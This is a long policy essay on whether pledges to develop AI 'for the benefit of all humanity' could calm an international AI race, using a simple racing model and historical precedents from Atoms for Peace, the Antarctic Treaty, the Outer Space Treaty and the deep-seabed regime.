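# "For the benefit of all humanity" in AI declarations and national strategies

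## What the pledges say and why they might calm a race

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly declared that artificial intelligence (AI) should serve all of humanity, and some of them have also published plans to lead the world in it. The United States has done both. In February 2026 it joined 89 other countries in endorsing the New Delhi declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), which opens with the belief that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Seven months earlier, President Trump wrote in the opening statement of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the country must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

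The New Delhi sentence is a universal-benefit clause: a sentence in an official text to the effect that a technology or a place should serve all people or all countries. Trump's sentence belongs to a dominance strategy, a national policy whose stated aim is to lead or outrank all rivals. The two do not strictly contradict each other, since a state can mean to win first and share afterwards. Its rivals, though, have to decide whether to believe in the sharing, and China, the rival that matters most here, endorsed the same declaration. Such clauses may have slowed the race between the two countries, merely existed beside it, or become one of its instruments. (A race, in this sense, is a competition in which each side speeds up, or accepts more risk, for fear that the other will get there first.)

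### Four kinds of text

The force of a clause depends on the kind of document it appears in. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and if one of them breaks it, the others have a legal complaint. A declaration has governments' political endorsement but creates no legal duty. Resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly, which member states adopt by consensus or by vote, are non-binding recommendations. A national strategy has no force abroad, but at home it directs agencies and money. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the American plan as enacted and as applying mainly to the government. American officials therefore have orders to carry out the plan, which contains the sentence about dominance, but nobody is obliged to carry out the text that contains the sentence about shared benefits.

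Where a phrase appears in a UN General Assembly resolution matters. The Assembly states its beliefs and motives in the preamble, in paragraphs that begin with words such as "Recognizing". It calls for action only in the numbered operative paragraphs, with verbs such as "Resolves", "Encourages" and "Calls upon". *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a resolution that the United States introduced, uses the words "for the benefit of all" in both places. In the preamble, they describe what good approaches to governing AI would be like. In operative paragraph 6, the Assembly encourages states to promote safe AI for the benefit of all, but only "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities and circumstances.

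The text has two further limits. Its first six operative paragraphs use the phrase "on mutually agreed terms" four times about sharing technology, knowledge or information, so a state that holds the technology can decline the terms. The text also covers only AI "in the non-military domain", so a government could follow every paragraph and still build military AI as fast as its budget allowed.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March 2024, which shows that no state objected strongly enough to force a count, but not that any state took on a duty. The New Delhi endorsements warrant the same caution. The short text uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its usual verbs are "recognize" and "take note". Iran and Israel endorsed it, as did Russia and Ukraine. A text that all four could accept in the same week probably required little of any of them.

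### Three promises in one phrase

"For the benefit of all" can mean at least three things, and the official wording tends not to distinguish them. It can mean that everyone will receive the gains from AI, such as medicines, cheaper services and tools for schools. It can mean that everyone will have a say in how states and companies develop and govern the technology. Or it can mean that an AI's own goals will take everyone's interests into account, so that a very capable system would not act only for its owner.

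A government can keep any one of these promises and break the others. For example, a poor country might get free access to an excellent diagnostic system but have no seat on the body that sets the rules for it, and depend on AI whose developers trained it to put another country's interests first.

All the texts call for the gains from AI to be shared. The New Delhi declaration does so in its first sentence, and *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, calls for AI to be used "for good and for all". Commitments to share decisions about AI are rarer and weaker. The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution stresses the urgency of supporting developing countries' "participation and representation" in the forums that govern AI, but it does so in the preamble. The endorsers at New Delhi spoke of cooperation and respect for national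 sovereignty but offered nobody a seat or a vote.

The pledges contain almost nothing about the goals of AI systems themselves. The term "human-centric" appears without a definition. The Bletchley governments came closest when they warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but the warning includes no pledge. It also doesn't specify whose intent, so a system that perfectly obeyed one general would be aligned with human intent.

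### Why inclusion might calm a race

The argument that inclusion removes a reason to race was made for the promise that governments rarely give. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal for a machine far more capable than any human. The machine should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and should act where those wishes agree. One of several reasons given was to avoid "creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", meaning the procedure that the programmers set running.

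Yudkowsky defended counting everyone's wishes with a thought experiment. Suppose al-Qaeda programmers are building such a machine, and they are skilled and afraid of their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one too. He would refuse to follow the Qur'an. The only advice he might accept is advice they would follow themselves, and they cannot ask him to count the wishes of Muslims alone, so they tell him to count everybody's. Yudkowsky arrives at the same rule when he asks what he would want from the terrorists. If both projects obey it, neither has much to fear from the other finishing first.

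He said he did not know whether two such cautious projects would still have something to fight over, but called it an interesting question.

In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, he added that counting everyone is a natural meeting point because no one can persuade third parties that his own wishes deserve more weight than his neighbour's. A commenter on that page objected that equal weights would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people who can wreck the arrangement. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the commenter argued, the obvious method is to give each party enough to keep it from defecting. I find no good reply to this in the original essay, and the objection is stronger for states. The United States has roughly 4 percent of the world's people and many of its leading laboratories, so an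 equal share per head would be a large concession.

Governments mostly promise to share the gains from AI. The argument that pledges might calm a race also applies to this promise, but less strongly, because the state must still want to share after it has won, when nobody may be able to make it do so. If the builders instead put everyone's interests into the machine's goals, the machine carries out the promise.

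### The stake in numbers

How much a pledge to share benefits can calm a race depends on how strongly rivals believe it. Suppose that, without a pledge, winning is worth W and losing is worth 0. The rival promises that, if it wins, the loser will receive something worth S, and the loser believes this with probability p. Losing is then worth pS, so winning is worth W − pS more than losing.

If W = 100 and S = 60, the stake is 100 − 6 = 94 at a belief of 0.1 and 100 − 54 = 46 at a belief of 0.9. A pledge that few believe barely lowers the stake, and making it more generous hardly helps. At a belief of 0.1, raising the offer from 60 to 90 lowers the stake only from 94 to 91, while keeping the offer at 60 and raising belief to 0.5 lowers it to 70.

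*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a smaller stake in winning affects safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The stake in winning is therefore e.

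Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each such win is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en, so reducing enmity always reduces the risk unless it is already zero.

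The example above fits this model if e is the stake divided by 100. The table shows the risk for two teams with μ = 0.5, both when capabilities are hidden and when everyone knows them.

| Belief in the pledge | Stake in winning | Disaster risk, capabilities hidden | Disaster risk, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 94 | 73% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 64% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 46 | 46% | 64% |

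The percentages depend on the choice of μ and are not forecasts, so the pattern matters more than the exact values. A pledge lowers the risk by 19 to 29 percentage points if rivals believe it, but by only one or two if they barely do. Openness about capabilities, which declarations often recommend alongside shared benefits, raises the risk again in this example, because a leader that can see a close rival behind it cuts corners.

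Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A universal-benefit clause attempts the last of these. But they take enmity as given in their model and do not explain how a sentence in a communiqué would change it.

A pledge to develop AI for the benefit of all humanity might not calm a race. A state gains if its rival believes the pledge and slows down, whether or not the state means to keep it, so a state could sign in order to get ahead. Because sincere and insincere governments both have this motive, a sensible rival learns little from the signature.

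Another weakness of the simple formula is that it holds W at 100 however much the winner gives away. That is reasonable for a vaccine design or a published method, which the winner still has after sharing it, but not for military superiority, which is worth less once the rival has it too. Defence ministries may be most worried about a part of the prize that no one can credibly offer to share.

Sharing technology in advance might work better than promising to share its benefits later. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on technology races, covers deals in which a leader shares some of its technology in return for restraint on the most dangerous kinds. Such deals can sometimes hold when the leader could not buy off the laggard with money, though under some conditions they hold only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

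*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause without needing reassurance. When they fear the rival's victory more, both race even with reassurance. In the intermediate case, which the paper calls Trust, each state would pause if it were sure that the other would, so diplomatic signals can decide the outcome. A joint pause is also easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, and a promise to share would help, if believed, by reducing that advantage. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life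 Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Even a fully believed pledge would not remove every pressure to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the forces behind racing into impatience for the benefits, the harm that each developer's risk-taking does to others, and the contest itself. A promise to share the prize most directly affects the contest.

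### What would count as restraint

Nobody can observe belief directly, so evidence that a pledge worked has to come from conduct. The relevant conduct is restraint, which means that a state forgoes, delays or reverses a costly step it would otherwise have taken to get ahead. Three observations together would support the claim that a pledge caused the restraint.

The state must give up an advantage in the race, such as a weapons programme or a block on a rival's supplies. Paying for training courses in poorer countries may be generous and useful, but it doesn't slow any competitor down. The decision to give up the advantage must also come after the pledge. If a ministry had already shelved the programme when its minister signed the declaration, the signature only recorded that decision.

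The third and hardest condition is that no other explanation fits better. Suppose a government postpones a large military AI project four months after endorsing a declaration. The delay is a real sacrifice, and it came after the pledge. But if parliament cut the defence budget around the same time, or the project had run out of chips, the declaration deserves little credit. The case that the declaration mattered is strong if the project had enough money and chips, the generals objected to the delay, and the minister answered them by citing the declaration. Governments seldom publish such exchanges until decades later, so this condition is easier to check for the pledges of the 1950s than for those of the 2020s.

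## Atoms for Peace and the Antarctic Treaty, 1953–1959

The United States has declassified much of what it did while making its pledges of the 1950s, including how many nuclear weapons it held each year. Two of those pledges suit the question well, one on the raw material of atomic bombs and the other on Antarctica. In both cases, the United States and the Soviet Union joined an agreement meant to serve the whole world at a time when each feared a surprise attack by the other.

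### Eisenhower's bank

Dwight Eisenhower, the American president, addressed the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) said that if governments could reverse the atomic build-up, they could turn the most destructive of forces into a great boon "for the benefit of all mankind". He also proposed a way to begin that reversal.

Eisenhower proposed that governments with atomic stockpiles, including the Soviet Union, give uranium and fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material in what he called a bank, and experts would use it in farming, medicine and especially power stations for regions short of electricity. Donors could no longer use this material in weapons, so each contribution would slightly weaken the donor while helping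 others.

David Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's founding treaty and later wrote the *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), explained the strategic reasoning in *Looking back*. The deposits were to reduce both stockpiles until neither side had enough for a decisive surprise attack. The agency would eventually also monitor a freeze on making new fissile material.

Deposits shrink a stockpile only if they outpace production, however, and Eisenhower's speech did not propose limiting production. He expected the first deposits to be small, and said that the American stockpile "increases daily". He also considered it a great virtue of the plan that it could start without a complete inspection system, probably because the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, had failed. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) recounts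 that interest in such schemes declined after Moscow rejected it. A plan without inspectors was easier to accept, but it would have left each side guessing how much the other was still producing.

The size of the deposits was another difficulty. If each side had given up the material for 50 bombs in 1953, the Soviet Union would have lost about two-fifths of its estimated 120 warheads, and the United States about 4 percent of its 1,169. Equal percentages would have been easier on the Soviet Union but would have preserved a tenfold American lead. Eisenhower left the ratio to private talks.

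### What the Statute kept

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being when its *Statute* (1956) entered into force on 29 July 1957. According to Fischer, Eisenhower had intended the agency to perform four main tasks, but by then it was unlikely to carry out any of them soon.

Article II of the IAEA Statute uses universal language, requiring the agency to seek to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy "to peace, health and prosperity throughout the world". Article IX keeps the proposed bank of fissile material but makes contributions optional. Members "may make available" whatever quantities they think advisable and may store the material themselves, so a nuclear power could contribute nothing or keep its contribution on its own territory. The Statute also requires the agency to act in line with UN disarmament policies and any agreements that follow from them, but the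 United States and the Soviet Union had concluded no such agreement by 1957.

The Statute is much stricter with countries that receive help. They must promise not to use that help for any military purpose. The agency can examine a reactor's design before approving the design and require records of the fissile material that goes in and comes out. It can also send inspectors, who have access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material. If they find a breach, the agency's Board of Governors must call on the state to correct it and inform the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does not comply, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the material back.

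These powers cover projects that the agency assists, and extend to other activities only if the states concerned request it. The United States and the Soviet Union were not required to request inspections of their nuclear weapons plants. The Statute therefore restrained countries that wanted help with nuclear energy, but did not limit the arms race between the two powers, which Eisenhower had hoped to reverse.

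The Statute went further than the AI declarations do in sharing decisions. Every member has one vote in the agency's General Conference. The Board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology and distributes others among the world's regions. But members gained a say only in running the agency, not in what any country did with its arsenal.

### Sixteen times as many warheads

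The American figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Soviet figures are estimates from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list published by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

| Year | US warheads | Total US explosive power (megatons) | US weapons built that year | Soviet warheads (estimate) |
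|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953, the speech | 1,169 | 73 | 345 | 120 |
| 1956, the Statute opens for signature | 3,692 | 9,189 | 1,379 | 426 |
| 1957, the Statute enters into force | 5,543 | 17,546 | 2,232 | 660 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 7,178 | 1,605 |

Between 1953 and 1960 the number of American warheads rose sixteenfold and their combined explosive power about 280-fold. In 1960 the United States was building nearly twenty weapons a day. The Soviet numbers also rose steeply, but they are rough, because the list they come from overstates the American stockpile by about a quarter in 1953 and a tenth in 1960.

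The build-up does not prove that Eisenhower was insincere, because it had causes that his proposed fuel bank would not have removed. Norris (2013) names three in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*: rivalry among the American armed services, a belief that better weapons would bring security, and an idea of deterrence that required constant readiness.

I know of no weapon that the United States gave up because of the Atoms for Peace speech, though the arsenal might have grown even faster without the pledge. Norris reports that an army general told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that the army alone required 151,000 nuclear weapons, while the whole American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967. Something must have held the generals back, but Norris does not mention Atoms for Peace. He does mention finite budgets as a limit on the purchase of bombers.

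### The reactor at Trombay

A harsher charge against Atoms for Peace is that it helped more countries get the bomb. Fifty years after the speech, Weiss (2003) concluded in *Atoms for Peace* that the programme had accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons.

The main example is CIRUS, a research reactor at Trombay in India. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Canada agreed to supply the reactor in 1955, and the United States agreed to supply its heavy water under Atoms for Peace. Heavy water slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. As the reactor runs, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which chemists can extract from the spent fuel. CIRUS started up in July 1960 and produced most of the plutonium for the device that India exploded on 18 May 1974.

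India had promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only", a clause that Abraham and Ramana quote, and had made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water. It then called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable written on the day of the test, the State Department official David Schneider (1974) wrote that the United States had warned India in 1970 that it would not regard any explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful. India did not accept that reading of its promise. Schneider found no deception in Indian officials' public statements about their nuclear policy.

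Safeguards could have mattered more than the wording, but they were weak. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes those on the reactor and the heavy water as lax. Schneider's cable cites a Canadian regulator's 1972 opinion that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap.

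The case against Atoms for Peace is somewhat overstated, however. The reactor itself came through the Colombo Plan, a separate aid scheme, and both supply deals predate the IAEA, so the two suppliers were responsible for the loose terms. A supply of plutonium also does not explain why India chose to test. In 1972 State Department analysts thought that the strongest incentive might be the status of a nuclear power. Foreign help probably brought the test forward, but it is hard to say by how many years, and Eisenhower himself had predicted that the knowledge would eventually spread to other countries, "possibly all others".

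Defenders of the programme reply that it led to the inspection system. The Statute allows the IAEA to take over the checks on a deal between two countries if they request it, and the United States adopted a policy of handing over the checks on its own deals. This made the agency the natural inspector for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of their civilian nuclear material. Nobody had planned this, and governments had at first regarded the agency's safeguards as a stopgap until they could agree on disarmament.

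By the fiftieth anniversary of the speech, defenders could add that there was no known case of material being diverted from a safeguarded nuclear power plant. *Stronger Measures Needed to Prevent Proliferation*, published in the American policy journal *Issues in Science and Technology*, called for an updated Atoms for Peace. The safeguarded plants' record is impressive but narrow, because it does not cover CIRUS, a research reactor under much weaker terms. India had also refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

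The critics and the defenders can both be right. Supplies sent before the checks were ready helped India, and later supplies gave other countries a reason to accept inspectors. The later arrangement resembles the bargain of technology for restraint in *IAEA Solution*. It restrained countries that did not yet have the bomb but set no limit on the Soviet arsenal or the American one, which kept growing until 1967.

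### A continent with nothing to win

Twelve governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. The preamble to *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) describes lasting peace there as "in the interest of all mankind" and says the continent should "continue" to be used only for peaceful purposes. The word "continue" suggests that the signatories were giving up little, since they were promising to leave the continent as it was. They also promised mankind less than Eisenhower had, offering peace but no share of any minerals or fish. They spoke on behalf of all mankind without consulting any other governments.

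The articles that follow are more exact. Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* bans "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon. It still allows military personnel and equipment for scientific research or other peaceful purposes, so a naval ship could carry supplies to a research station. Article V prohibits all nuclear explosions in Antarctica, whatever their stated purpose, so the argument India later made about CIRUS would not have worked there.

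Seven of the signatories claimed parts of the continent: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some of the claims overlapped, and other countries did not recognise them (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). In Article IV, the negotiators left these disputes unsettled. The treaty "does not confirm or deny" the claims (Sands and Galizzi, 2012, *Antarctic Treaty, 1 December 1959*), so all seven governments could sign without telling their voters that they had surrendered territory.

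The same article also removed a reason to race. Without it, each new hut, flag or expedition might have strengthened a claim, so a government that saw its neighbour building would have had to build too. Under Article IV, nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, so getting ahead in Antarctica no longer brought any legal advantage. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, this lowers the stake in winning, and it worked without anyone having to believe a promise about sharing. The freeze lasts only as long as the treaty, though, so a government that expected it to collapse would still have had some reason to keep its stations open.

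Article VII lets the parties appoint their own observers and requires all areas of Antarctica, including every station, installation and piece of equipment there, to be open "at all times to inspection" (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020). The United States and the Soviet Union could therefore send their own nationals to inspect each other's stations. Under the IAEA's Statute, by contrast, inspectors go to countries that have received help or invited them.

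### Why the Antarctic Treaty held

The Antarctic Treaty is still in force more than sixty years later. The simplest explanation is that the stakes were low. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union needed Antarctica for its defence, and nobody was close to making large profits there. States gave up little by following the rules, and breaking them would have caused a scandal for little gain.

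The Antarctic Treaty and India's promise to Canada both set the rule "peaceful purposes only," but the Antarctic negotiators also listed forbidden activities. These specific prohibitions helped because they left less to argue about. Building a fortification, for example, was banned whatever the builder intended.

Breaches of the Antarctic Treaty would also have been easy to find. There were few stations, and observers could see the runways, fuel and regular shipments by sea or air that a military base needs. A few kilograms of plutonium missing from a reactor's accounts are far harder to notice.

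These explanations are inferences from the text and the setting, and a single case is not enough to tell them apart. Low stakes may account for most of the success, since governments accept precise bans and foreign inspectors more readily where they have little to hide. If so, copying the treaty's articles into an agreement about a more valuable technology would not reproduce the result. Antarctica is also only modest evidence of restraint in the strict sense. The claimants gave up the chance to extend their claims, but it is less clear that either superpower gave up a base it wanted.

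The preamble added little to the treaty's practical effect. The bans, the freeze on claims and the right of inspection would have bound every signatory even if the negotiators had deleted it. Under the preamble alone, a government could have fortified a harbour in the name of peace, and no other government would have had the right to inspect it.

The United States and the Soviet Union could write strict rules for themselves when they wanted to. In the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, each agreed to let the other's observers into its Antarctic stations. But they had accepted no ban, limits or inspections for their nuclear arsenals, and the United States built another 7,178 nuclear weapons in the year after signing the treaty.

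## Outer space and the deep seabed, from 1967

The Antarctic Treaty had worked, but neither superpower badly wanted Antarctica. In January 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with similar rules for the Moon, which both were spending heavily to reach. That November Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the deep ocean floor should serve all mankind and that the money from it should go mainly to poor countries. Diplomats took fifteen years to turn his idea into a treaty, which included the rates that a mining company would have to pay.

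### The Outer Space Treaty

The *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, known as the Outer Space Treaty, entered into force in October 1967. The Antarctic Treaty had put the interest of all mankind in its preamble, but the Outer Space Treaty puts its universal-benefit clause in Article I, which is binding. The exploration and use of outer space "shall" be carried out "for the benefit and ...", whatever their level of development, and shall be "the province of all mankind".

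The treaty does not define "benefit" or "province", and no body has the job of checking whether any country has benefited. The next paragraph of Article I, which is easier to apply, lets every state explore and use space "on a basis of equality", with free access to all areas of the Moon and other celestial bodies. In 1967 only two states could send anything to the Moon, so equal freedom mostly suited them.

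Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states from appropriating any part of outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or "by any other means". Its effect is similar to that of the freeze on Antarctic claims. Astronauts could plant a flag, but their country would not own the ground under it. The article doesn't mention rock that a crew digs up and takes away, an omission that mattered little in 1967 but has since become important.

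Article IV's rules on weapons are more exact. States may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, install them on a celestial body or station them in space in any other way, according to Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, quoted in *SPS International Agreements*, a study of the law on solar power satellites. President Lyndon Johnson told the Senate that states also may not build military bases, test weapons or hold manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and that each may visit the others' installations there.

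The orbital ban does not cover conventional weapons or nuclear missiles that only pass through space on the way to a target. The right to visit applies only on celestial bodies, so it does not allow anyone to inspect a suspicious satellite. In November 1967, less than a month after the treaty entered into force, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, disclosed that the Soviet Union was testing a weapon to exploit the limits of the orbital ban. The rocket would put a warhead into a low orbit and bring it down before it had completed one circuit of the Earth. McNamara said that this would not breach the treaty.

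Article IV turned a decision the United States and the Soviet Union had already made into a legal duty. In 1963 both had stated that they did not intend to station nuclear weapons in orbit, and the General Assembly had called on all states to refrain from doing so. Bombs in orbit would also have been more expensive and harder to control than missiles in silos. Neither power is known to have stationed one there, and Article IV may deserve some credit, since the legal duty may have helped later, when a new government or a new technology might have tempted one side to reconsider.

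### The race to July 1969

The benefit clause had no visible effect on the Moon race. A few hours after the signing ceremony in Washington, a fire during a launch-pad test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. In April 1967 the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when Soyuz 1 crashed. Soviet managers had launched it even though its uncrewed test flights had gone badly. Both programmes suspended crewed flights for more than a year to repair their spacecraft, then resumed them.

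In August 1968 NASA's managers decided to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December. The lunar lander was late, and intelligence reports suggested that a Soviet crew might make the trip first. The Saturn V rocket had flown only twice, both times without a crew, and on the second flight two engines had shut down early.

A Soviet Moon rocket failed in February 1969, and another exploded on 3 July, wrecking its launch pad. On 20 July two Americans landed on the Moon and left a plaque that read "We came in peace for all mankind". A Soviet robot probe meant to bring back soil crashed into the Moon the next day, before the Americans took off.

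NASA's spending peaked in 1966, before the Outer Space Treaty existed, and fell every year from 1967 to 1969. The decline is weak evidence that the treaty restrained the United States, because NASA had already paid for most of the expensive development by 1966 and Congress wanted savings during the Vietnam War. The Moon landing still met the deadline President Kennedy had set in 1961.

Article II probably lowered the stakes a little by ruling out ownership of lunar territory. But the main prize was being first, which a winner cannot share. The United States did share what it could without weakening its lead, when President Nixon gave tiny pieces of Moon rock to 135 countries.

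### Whether Article I created a duty to share

"Shall" in a binding treaty normally creates a duty. But in April 1967 the US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations wrote that the first paragraph of Article I left the country as free as before to decide how to share what it gained from space. The Senate then consented unanimously to ratification.

On this reading, the clause is legally binding, but each state decides for itself what it requires. A government that published some photographs and withheld everything else could claim to have complied. The committee's view did not bind the treaty's other parties, and developing countries pressed for years for a firmer obligation in a UN subcommittee, under an agenda item known as "space benefits".

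The UN General Assembly ended the argument in 1996 by adopting, without a vote, the *Declaration on International Cooperation in the Exploration and Use of Outer Space*. The declaration repeats the language of Article I and calls for particular attention to the needs of developing countries. It also leaves states "free to determine all aspects of their participation" in cooperation, on an "equitable and mutually acceptable basis". *The 1996 UN-Declaration on "Space Benefits"* (Benkö and Schrogl, 1996) called the declaration an authoritative interpretation of the principle of cooperation in Article I and the end of the North–South debate.

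If so, the debate ended close to where the Senate committee had started. Schrogl worked for the German Space Agency, so his judgment came from the spacefaring side. Rich countries had promised to cooperate but kept the right to choose with whom and on what terms. The phrase "mutually agreed terms" preserves the same right in the General Assembly's 2024 AI resolution.

The declaration could not amend the treaty, so some lawyers still think there is more to find in Article I. In *For the Benefit of All Peoples*, a master's thesis written in Vienna, Töpfer (2026) set out to interpret the article's first paragraph comprehensively.

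### The Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords

Developing countries had more success, on paper, with the Moon Agreement of 1979, which declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. This is a stronger idea than a "province" because it means that no state may own the area and that those who exploit it must share the gains. The parties promised to set up an international regime for lunar mining once mining was about to become feasible, partly to share the benefits equitably.

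The General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement by consensus, but most states never accepted it as law. The UN Treaty Collection's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists 17 parties, while the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 116 for the Outer Space Treaty. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the Moon Agreement. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* records that France and India signed in the early 1980s but have never ratified, and that Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024.

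Saudi Arabia gave notice of its withdrawal about six months after signing the Artemis Accords, the American alternative. The United States and seven other countries drew up these non-binding principles in 2020. SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026) lists ten, including peaceful purposes, the release of scientific data and space resources. The signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II. On this reading, whoever extracts the resources may keep them.

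The Accords have spread quickly. Portugal became the 60th signatory in January 2026 and Vietnam the 78th that autumn, as MeteoWeb's *Spazio* (2026) reports. Signing is easy, since a country needs neither a space programme nor any plan to go to the Moon. Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands belong to both the Accords and the Moon Agreement and apparently consider the two compatible. China and Russia, which are planning their own lunar station, have not signed.

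The universal language remains, although the commitments behind it have changed. When Uzbekistan signed, NASA (2026) described the commitment as one to space exploration "for the benefit of all". In the same announcement, its deputy administrator, Matt Anderson, said that President Trump had directed the agency to build a Moon base. The signatories may use what they extract. They must give other countries scientific data and help in an emergency, but not a share of the proceeds. The United States does not want a treaty that would require such a share. In a transcript from the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, a delegate, evidently the American one, said that no further legally binding agreements were needed.

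### A price for the seabed

The potato-sized nodules on parts of the deep ocean floor contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1970s several Western companies thought they might soon be able to collect them at a profit, so negotiators discussing the seabed had to be more specific than those discussing the Moon.

The result was Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments adopted in 1982. Article 136 reads, in full, "The Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind", where the Area means the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Under Article 140, states and companies must carry out all activities there "for the benefit of mankind as a whole", with particular regard to developing countries. The same article requires a new body, the International Seabed Authority, to arrange for the financial gains to be shared equitably, whereas no body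 had ever been responsible for collecting money from activities in outer space.

An annex to the Convention fixed the amounts. A mining company could pay the Authority 5 percent of the market value of its processed metals for the first ten years of production and 12 percent after that. A mine producing metal worth $500 million a year would have owed $25 million a year at first and $60 million a year later, or $850 million over twenty years. Alternatively, the company could pay a lower charge plus 35 to 70 percent of its net proceeds, depending on the year and the rate of return.

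Besides making payments, each applicant had to survey and propose an area big enough for two mines of equal value. The Authority would choose one of the two sites and reserve it for the applicant's competitors, either developing countries or the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run. If the Enterprise could not buy the equipment it needed on the open market, the applicant had to supply its own technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms.

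The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against the Convention in April 1982, while 130 states voted in favour and 17 abstained. In July President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. He objected to the compulsory transfer of technology, to limits on production, to a procedure that let other states later amend the rules without American consent, and to a decision-making system that gave Washington too little influence. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

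In 1970 the United States voted for a General Assembly declaration that called the seabed the common heritage of mankind, but it later objected to some of the obligations attached to that principle. American governments were apparently willing to accept payments. Earlier in 1970, President Nixon had himself proposed a seabed treaty under which miners would pay substantial royalties, mainly to help developing countries. American governments were less willing to let a body they could not control set the rules, or to hand over technology, and both requirements would have reduced the American lead.

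### What the 1994 Agreement removed

By late 1993 sixty states had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all were developing countries, so the system for sharing the benefits of seabed mining would have begun with almost no members able to mine. To bring in the industrial countries, negotiators rewrote Part XI in an additional agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in July 1994.

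| | 1982 Convention | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Payments by miners | Fixed rates, such as 5 and then 12 percent of metal value | The Authority sets rates in line with mining on land |
| Technology | Miners must supply it on request | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it on the market or enter joint ventures |
| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states must finance it | No duty to finance it |
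| Production | A ceiling protects producers on land | No ceiling |
| Later amendments | Three-quarters of the members can bind the rest | This procedure no longer applies |

The Agreement kept the common heritage principle and the reserved sites. It also set aside a seat on the Authority's governing Council for the country with the largest economy, which was the United States.

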